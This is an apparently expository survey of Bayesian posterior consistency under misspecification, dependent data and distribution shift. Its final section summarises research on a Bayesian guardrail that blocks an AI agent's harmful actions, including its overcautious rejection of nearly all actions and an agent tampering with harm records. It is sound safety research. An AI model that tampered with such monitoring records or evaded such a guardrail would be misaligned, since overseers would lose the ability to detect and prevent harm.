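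For a single normal hypothesis with fixed σ², a smaller logarithmic loss means a smaller squared error, since the loss is the squared error divided by 2σ² plus a constant. This does not hold for the learner's predictive distribution, which is a mixture whose variance is not constant. Its very precise predictions at the origin make up for poor predictions elsewhere. Someone who only wants to compress the data, or to bet on it at odds, loses nothing by using the ordinary posterior, but it gives a bad estimate of the regression function even when the logarithmic loss is low.

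Hypercompression can be a warning sign of misspecification. If f* were the true distribution, Markov's inequality implies that the learner's total loss at a given sample size would be at least K lower than that of f* with probability at most e^(−K). In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's runs, the learner's total loss was more than 30 lower after about 90 observations, which would have a probability below 10⁻¹³ under f*. A learner who does not know f* cannot calculate this margin exactly, but can compare its predictions on new data with those of the individual hypotheses that look best.

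### SafeBayes

The proposed remedy is a power posterior. For a correct model with KL support, any learning rate η below 1 gives Hellinger consistency, but a misspecified model may need a much smaller η. In the classification example with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the posterior still favors the bad classifiers at η = 0.9, and it favors c₀ only if η is below about 0.8.

To see why a small enough η works, replace each hypothesis f with

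g = f0 × (f/f*)^η.

The ordinary posterior over these new hypotheses is the same as the power posterior over the old ones, because the factors f0 and f* cancel. The new version of f* is f0, so the new model contains the truth and the consistency theorems for correct models apply. This requires that no new hypothesis g integrates to more than 1, so the average of (f/f*)^η under f0 must be at most 1 for every f. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, this holds for all η up to some critical value. In the classification example, the critical value is about 0.39, so the condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

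The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate a suitable η from the data. The obvious Bayesian method fails. It predicts each observation from the earlier ones and chooses the η with the smallest total loss, but the mixture's loss is lowest exactly when hypercompression occurs, so the method tends to choose an η close to 1.

SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, changes one step. At each observation, it calculates each hypothesis's logarithmic loss and then averages these losses over the power posterior, instead of averaging the hypotheses' predictions first. In the regression example above, the mixture has a loss of −0.90, but its members have an average loss of 3.02, so SafeBayes rejects any η that leads to such a posterior. A second version calculates the loss of the single hypothesis whose parameters are the posterior means.

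In the experiments, the algorithm tried 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256, evenly spaced on a log scale. For n observations, it must compute 25n posteriors, which is feasible in these models because the posterior has an explicit formula.

Both versions worked well. They consistently chose values of η below 1 (about 0.4 in the polynomial example) and soon settled on the correct four variables. They needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach a given squared error, as expected, since the half of the data at the origin carries almost no information about the coefficients. Adding more variables hardly affected them. When the model was correct, they performed slightly worse than the ordinary posterior.

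Other common methods did not solve the problem. In one experiment, the learner used a single model with all 50 variables. For the posterior mean of the coefficients, choosing η in this model is the same as choosing the penalty 1/η in ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. Setting the penalty by maximising the marginal likelihood gave the best results when the noise was constant, but failed when half the data were at the origin. The longer 2014 paper also reports serious problems with the model selection criteria AIC and BIC, and with cross-validation.

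The theory behind SafeBayes is weaker than these results suggest. Grünwald's 2012 theorem shows that SafeBayes concentrates on hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is close to the minimum, given enough prior probability near f*. But the theorem assumes that the ratio of any two densities in the model is bounded, which is false for normal regression, and it applies to the average of the n successive posteriors instead of the final one. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that both restrictions are artefacts of the proof. SafeBayes also depends on the order of the observations, even when the order has no meaning. A leave-one-out version avoids this and performed similarly in their experiments, but no theorem supports it.

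### How artificial are the examples?

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their regression data are "evilly chosen". Anyone who plotted the data would notice that half the points coincide, and a model with separate noise variances would solve the problem. The failure persisted on a smaller scale when they varied the data so that the easy points lay elsewhere, had some noise of their own, and followed a regression function other than 0. They also cite work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes predicted substantially better than the ordinary posterior on several real data sets.

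A strict Bayesian would change the model instead of the updating rule. Grünwald and van Ommen agree when the goal is to understand the data, and suggest using SafeBayes as a diagnostic, since an η chosen far below 1 indicates a problem with the model. But people often use a model for a specific purpose even though they know it is false. For example, some text models ignore word order, and it is hard to list all the ways their errors might depend on the data. For such models, a learning rate below 1 at least helps the posterior find the best hypothesis available.

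This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the evidence for the failure is limited. The classification result is a proof about an infinite collection of classifiers that nobody would use. The regression result concerns a realistic model, but it is a simulation, and the posterior recovers whenever the number of variables is finite. Together, these results make the failure a practical worry mainly when the number of plausible hypotheses is large relative to the sample and the noise varies a lot across the data.

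### Choosing the learning rate

SafeBayes is one of many methods for choosing η, which have different aims. Jewson's 2026 review describes SafeBayes as a way to improve prediction in linear models and groups it separately from methods designed to give credible intervals the right coverage. This difference in aim matters even in very simple models.

When a normal model with variance 1 is fitted to data with a standard deviation of 2, η = 1/4 corrects the coverage of the 95 percent interval for the mean. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is the sample mean for every η. The average loss that SafeBayes calculates after i observations then depends on η only through the term 1/(2iη), which shrinks as η grows. SafeBayes therefore keeps the largest value, η = 1, and coverage stays at 67 percent. This meets SafeBayes's own standard, since the posterior already concentrates on the right mean, but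 it would disappoint a user who took "safe" to mean correct coverage.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that a learner is not justified in giving η a prior and estimating it from the same data as the model's other unknown parameters. In the normal model, for instance, raising the density to the power η and rescaling it to integrate to 1 gives another normal density, with variance 1/η. The learner would then be estimating the noise variance of a larger model, not deciding how much to trust the original one.

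Lee and colleagues instead split the data in two. They use the first part to compute a power posterior for each η and the second to compute a posterior over η. They propose scoring the held-out observations either separately, which favors values of η that predict well, or jointly, which favors values whose power posterior gives high density to the pseudo-true parameter.

Their normal example shows why the second aim requires separate data. Suppose the true mean is 0, the prior on it is standard normal, and the learner has 100 observations with variance 1. If the sample mean is 0.1, one standard error from the truth, the learning rate η that gives the true mean the highest posterior density is 0.99. If the sample mean is 0.2, the best η is 0.24. The model is correct in both cases. The best η depends on how far the sample mean is from the true mean, which the learner cannot determine from that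 sample alone.

Scoring by prediction also has a limitation, which Lee and colleagues attribute to McLatchie and others (2025). As the sample used to compute the power posterior grows, all learning rates in a bounded range come to give the same predictions, those of the maximum likelihood estimate. With 10,000 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a flat prior on the mean, the predictive variance is 1.0001 for η = 1 and 1.0004 for η = 1/4. No realistic amount of held-out data could distinguish these, yet the credible interval for the mean is twice as wide with η = 1/4. Prediction can reveal a bad learning rate when there are many parameters relative to the data, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, but it cannot show how wide intervals should be in large samples.

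Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed another method, which chooses η with a posterior predictive check. The check compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. Their rule takes the smallest η for which the check gives a p-value of at least 0.10. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, June 2026) rules out this method for linear regression with normal noise.

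If the noise variance is known and the prior on the coefficients is flat, the p-value is the same for every η. The posterior mean is always the least-squares estimate, and the simulated noise comes from the original model, so neither depends on η. The check eventually rejects every η if the assumed variance is too small, and accepts every η if it is too large.

If the variance is unknown and has the standard reference prior, the p-value varies with η but does not depend on the data. Both the observed and the simulated fit are proportional to the residual variance, which cancels. The sample size and the number of coefficients therefore determine the chosen η, which is usually the smallest value on the grid.

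Le measured the effect in simulations with 80 observations and 3 coefficients, where the rule always chose η = 0.1. The 90 percent prediction intervals contained 97 to 99 percent of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those based on held-out data. This happened with correctly specified, heavy-tailed and contaminated data. Strong priors on the coefficients make the p-value depend on the data again, but Le notes that it then reflects disagreement between the prior and the data, which is not the same as misspecification.

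The result does not apply to the complex model of changing word meanings for which Zafar and Nicholls reported good results. For models close to normal linear regression, Le recommends calculating the p-value for each η on the grid before fitting anything. If none is below 0.10, the check cannot help, and held-out data are a better guide.

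## 2007–2026: dependent data and distribution shift

Nearly all the theorems on posterior concentration so far assume that the observations are independent draws from one density f0. Much real data does not fit this assumption. In a regression, the distribution of the response varies with the input. In a time series, each value depends on earlier ones, and sometimes the process itself changes. The bound on total prediction error holds in all these cases if the true distribution has positive prior probability, but results about the posterior need new conditions and a new measure of distance.

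### Independent observations with different distributions

Suppose the observations are independent, but observation i has its own true density, and each candidate f also gives it its own density. Let H_i be the Hellinger distance between these two densities. The formula for √R_n then becomes

E₀√R_n(f) = (1 − H_1²/2) × … × (1 − H_n²/2) ≤ exp(−½(H_1² + … + H_n²)).

The average of the squared distances therefore replaces H². Choi and Ramamoorthi credit Le Cam and Lucien Birgé with proving that tests with exponentially small error rates exist when this average separates the truth from a convex set of alternatives. Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007), in *Convergence rates of posterior distributions for noniid observations*, extended the rate theorem to such data. One of their examples is a regression for counts whose mean is an unknown increasing function of the input.

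Choi and Schervish (2007), in *On posterior consistency in nonparametric regression problems*, studied responses of the form Y_i = η(x_i) + noise, where the learner knows neither the function η nor the noise variance. Choi and Schervish, in *Posterior Consistency in Nonparametric Regression Problems under Gaussian Process Priors*, a technical report on the same problem, extend Schwartz's theorem to independent observations with different distributions. For each candidate, let K_i and V_i be the mean and variance, under the truth, of the log-likelihood ratio against the candidate from observation i. The theorem assumes that

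- for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the candidates with K_i < ε for every i, within a set where the sum of V_i/i² is finite;
- there is a sieve whose complement has exponentially small prior probability; and
- there are tests whose false rejection rates have a finite sum, and whose rates of failing to reject are exponentially small for all the wrong candidates in the sieve.

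Choi and Schervish follow Schwartz's proof except in how they handle the denominator. The ordinary law of large numbers applies only to identically distributed terms, so they use Kolmogorov's version, which requires the condition on V_i.

They apply the theorem to Gaussian process priors, under which the values of η at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The true function must be continuously differentiable on the unit interval, the prior on the noise scale must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true value, and the Gaussian process's covariance function must have continuous fourth partial derivatives, as many popular ones do. The sieve contains the functions whose values and slopes are bounded by a multiple of √n. Because normal distributions have light tails, the prior probability outside the sieve is exponentially small in n, while the sieve's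 entropy grows only like √n.

If the inputs are random draws from a distribution Q, the posterior is Hellinger consistent for the joint density of input and response. The squared distance between two joint densities is the average, over inputs drawn from Q, of the squared distance between their densities for the response, so large errors on rare inputs add little to it. For example, suppose Q is uniform and a candidate function matches η except for a spike of height 1,000 on an interval of length 0.001. Its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is at most 0.002, but its average absolute error is about 1. A sample of 100 inputs misses the spike about 90 percent of the time. Choi and Schervish prove consistency in average absolute error only for inputs spread evenly by design or functions with a known bound.

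Averaging can also make consistency trivial. In the earlier example where observation i is normal with mean θ/2^i, the average squared distance from the truth tends to 0 for every candidate θ, so the posterior is consistent in this sense even though it does not concentrate at the true θ.

### Inputs that the learner has never seen

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the relation between input and response stays the same. Consistency averaged over the training input distribution Q gives no guarantee on any set of inputs that has probability 0 under Q.

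Suppose Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, with standard normal noise and independent standard normal priors on the two coefficients. If x₂ is 0 in every training example, the likelihood does not depend on β₂, so the posterior for β₂ stays standard normal however many observations there are. The learner's predictions converge to the truth wherever x₂ is 0, but at an input with x₂ = 3 the predictive distribution has a variance of at least 10 instead of 1. If β₁ is known, H² between the predictive and true distributions at that input is 0.48 when the true β₂ is 0 and 1.33 when it is 2.

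A learner could instead predict with the most probable value of each coefficient, which sets β₂ to 0. This prediction is exactly right if β₂ is 0, but H² is 1.98 if β₂ is 2. A learner whose prior reflects what it actually believes about β₂ should therefore prefer the wide prediction.

In a neural network, the prior on an individual weight rarely reflects a belief about its value. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed how such a prior can harm predictions when test inputs differ from the training data. In the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the network receives as 0. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the weights attached to these pixels have the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior. When noise brightens the corners of a test image, each network sampled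 from the posterior multiplies that noise by random weights. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives the corner weights towards 0, so the network ignores the noise there.

Two pixels that are always equal cause the same problem as an input that is always 0. The data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the failures to linear dependencies of this kind.

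They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but computationally demanding, and compared the results with ordinary training. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a Bayesian ResNet-20 network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44 percent, against 69 percent for ordinary training. For convolutional networks trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions were almost 20 percentage points less accurate. With one common prior, their accuracy on foggy or brightened digits fell to chance, while an ensemble of ten ordinarily trained networks stayed above 90 percent.

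These results are from 2021 and mostly for small networks, because accurate sampling took hours on eight processors even for those. The argument about unused weights applies to networks of any size, but it assumes accurate sampling, and Izmailov and colleagues explain why many approximations to the posterior that take less computation avoid the problem. They addressed it with a prior that has low variance for first-layer weights in directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. This prior improved accuracy on shifted data, and it seems to describe people's beliefs about corner pixels better than the usual prior does.

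### Dependent data and wrong hypotheses

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, dropped both independence and the assumption that some hypothesis is true. Distances between whole processes are of little use here, because an observer with unlimited data could tell apart any two different ergodic processes (those whose long-run frequencies are the same in almost every run) with certainty. H² between their distributions over infinite sequences is therefore always 2. Shalizi instead used the divergence rate h(θ), the long-run KL divergence per observation between the true process and hypothesis θ. For independent draws from one distribution, this is the ordinary KL divergence.

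Let h* be the lowest rate the prior reaches, so that the hypotheses with rates below h* + ε have positive prior probability for every ε > 0. Apart from a technical condition on measurability, Shalizi assumes that

- h(θ) exists for every hypothesis, and (1/n) ln R_n(θ) converges to −h(θ) with probability 1;
- the hypotheses with finite h(θ) have positive prior probability;
- there is a sieve G_n whose complement has prior probability at most a constant times e^(−βn), with β > 2h*, on which this convergence is uniform and whose lowest rate tends to h*;
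- the sieve grows slowly enough that, by observation n, the integral of R_n over G_n has settled near its long-run rate; and
- for any set A with positive prior probability, the lowest rate in the part of A inside G_n tends to the lowest rate in A.

The posterior density at θ then shrinks like e^(−n(h(θ) − h*)), to first order in the exponent. The posterior probability of any set on which the lowest value of h exceeds h* tends to 0. This extends Berk's result about the pseudo-true distribution to dependent data.

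The sieve is necessary because some hypotheses track the data. For any record the learner has seen, there is a hypothesis that the same record will repeat forever, which gives the record probability 1. New data soon refute it, but a similar hypothesis then fits the longer record. The prior must give such hypotheses very little probability. Shalizi calls the assumption about slow growth "frankly annoying" because it is awkward to check. The conditions also cannot be verified from the prior alone, because β must exceed 2h*, which depends on the true process.

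In Shalizi's example, the "even process", each toss of a fair coin adds either a single 0 or a pair of 1s to the sequence, so the 1s always come in runs of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains of every finite order k, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the last k symbols and is never 0. All of them are false, because the last k symbols do not show whether a run of more than k ones has odd or even length so far. Chains with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the truth in divergence rate, so h* is 0, but no chain attains it. The posterior therefore keeps moving to chains with longer memories. Every chain gives positive probability to the pattern 010, which the even process never produces.

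Shalizi also states that H² between the learner's predictive distribution and the true distribution of the next symbol eventually stays below any number above h*. This is too strong, because the proof uses h(θ), an average over steps, as a bound on the error at each step. Suppose the data come from the even process and the learner's only hypothesis is a fair coin. Then h* is 0.231, but whenever the current run of 1s has odd length, the next symbol must be a 1 and H² is 0.586.

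The statement is true of the average error. The total of H² over n predictions is still eventually at most 4 ln n + ln(1/I_n), where I_n is the integral of R_n over the prior, because the bound holds without independence. Shalizi proves from only the first assumption in the list that ln(1/I_n)/n eventually stays below any number above h*.

With the Markov chains, the average error thus tends to 0, but the error at individual steps does not. In a million symbols, the longest run of 1s is usually about 36 to 38 long, while the sieve then contains only chains with a memory of up to 28. Late in such a run, each chain gives another 1 the same probability at every step. Each further 1 shifts the posterior towards the chains that gave it a higher probability, so the learner's probability of another 1 can only rise, while the true probability alternates between one half and 1. Runs longer than the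 sieve's longest memory keep occurring, but they take up a shrinking share of the sequence.

### A coin that changes

Shalizi remarks that it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if the likelihood's past performance did not indicate its future performance. Even when the learner does succeed, it can recover slowly, as when a coin's probability of heads changes.

Suppose a coin's heads probability is 0.2 for the first 1,000 tosses and 0.8 after that. The learner has a uniform prior over coins with a fixed heads probability, so it predicts roughly the frequency of heads so far. The table assumes that heads come up exactly as often as expected.

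| Tosses since the change | Learner's probability of heads | 95 percent credible interval | H² from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 9,000 | 0.74 | 0.731 to 0.749 | 0.005 |
| 59,000 | 0.79 | 0.787 to 0.793 | 0.0002 |

After 1,000 more tosses, the learner is nearly certain that the heads probability is close to 0.5, although it has never been 0.5. After n total tosses, the error is 600/n and the half-width of the interval is about 0.78/√n, so the interval excludes the true value until n is nearly 600,000.

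The learner eventually converges on 0.8, as Shalizi's theorem implies, because the first 1,000 tosses become a negligible share of the data. If the coin keeps changing, the learner may never converge. Suppose the coin's probability of heads alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, changing each time the total number of tosses has grown tenfold. The learner's probability of heads then swings between about 0.25 and 0.75 forever. The average log-likelihood has no limit for most hypotheses, which violates Shalizi's first assumption.

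The remedy is to include hypotheses in the prior under which the coin changes. Suppose the learner gives probability one half to a constant coin and one half to a single change, which comes after toss k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)). The heads probabilities before and after the change have independent uniform priors. Given that a change occurs, the true change point has a prior probability of about one in a million. Each toss after the change adds an average of 0.83 to the log evidence against a coin that still has probability 0.2, so the learner typically detects the change within about 20 tosses.

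Over the 10,000 tosses, the learner's total expected KL error is at most about 22, compared with about 730 for the learner who considers only constant coins. The choice between the two types of hypothesis contributes ln 2 to the bound of 22, the change point 13.8 and the two unknown probabilities about 7. If the coin never changes, allowing for a change adds at most ln 2 to the total error, relative to considering only constant coins.

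Allowing any number of changes adds more error. If the prior gives the coin a 0.001 probability of changing at every toss, a coin that never changes has prior probability 0. The learner always gives at least 0.1 percent probability to a change just before the next toss, so its predictions never quite converge. The extra KL error is at most about 0.001 per toss, or 10 over 10,000 tosses, and the bound on the total keeps growing. A higher prior probability of change speeds up recovery after a change but makes the permanent errors larger. Allowing for changes also helps only if the prior includes the kind of change that occurs.

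### Bounding the risk from an unknown truth

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply consistency results to AI safety. They consider a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm is too high. Their learner has a countable list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. They aim to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

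When the data are independent draws from one distribution, their consistency proposition is the countable case of Doob's theorem. A true theory with positive prior probability therefore has the highest posterior probability from some point on.

To bound the probability of harm from an action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior probability, another theory can have a larger product only if it assigns a higher probability of harm, so the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability. The proposition does not give the amount of data this takes, so the learner has no way to check whether the bound already holds.

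Consistency can fail when the observations are not identically distributed. Bengio and colleagues give an example in their appendix with two theories about a binary sequence. The first symbol is a 1 with probability 0.05 under the true theory and with certainty under the false one. Under both theories, all later symbols are tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the true theory has prior probability 0.1. If the first symbol is a 1, the true theory's posterior probability falls to 0.0055 and stays there, because no later symbol distinguishes the theories. The example that Bengio and colleagues cite for this kind of failure is a fair coin with only two biased candidates, like Berk's, so it instead shows a failure where the truth has prior probability 0.

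Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that holds for any kind of dependence. If the true theory has prior probability π₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δπ₀. This posterior probability is π₀/I_n, so it falls below δπ₀ only if I_n exceeds 1/δ. Under the truth, I_n starts at 1 and its expected next value is never above its current one. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to all times at once, the probability that I_n ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. In the example, with δ = 0.05, the guaranteed floor is 0.005, so there is almost no room to improve the guarantee.

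Two bounds on harm each hold at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The first multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then divides the largest product by δπ₀. This bound is often above 1 and therefore useless. For the second, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δπ₀, the true theory always stays in this set, so the highest harm estimate in the set is a valid bound.

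Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.6, respectively. The posterior average probability of harm is 0.01. With α = 0.005, all four theories stay in the set and the bound is 0.6. With α = 0.02, the last theory drops out and the bound falls to 0.02. The safe choice of α depends on π₀, which the learner can only guess.

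Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards and an episode ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent had 1,024 equally likely theories, so for δ = 0.05 the guarantee requires α below 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low, and the settings covered by the theorem were too cautious to be useful in this game. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as using the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the posterior and the need for a prior that includes a correct theory.

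They also discuss two theories that agree on all the data so far, one about when harm occurs and the other about when the recording system registers harm. While the system works properly, the ratio of their posterior probabilities never changes, just as the posterior for the coefficient of an input that is always 0 stays the same as its prior. If α is small enough, both theories will probably stay in the set. A guardrail that uses the highest harm estimate could then block a first attempt to tamper with the records, if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.
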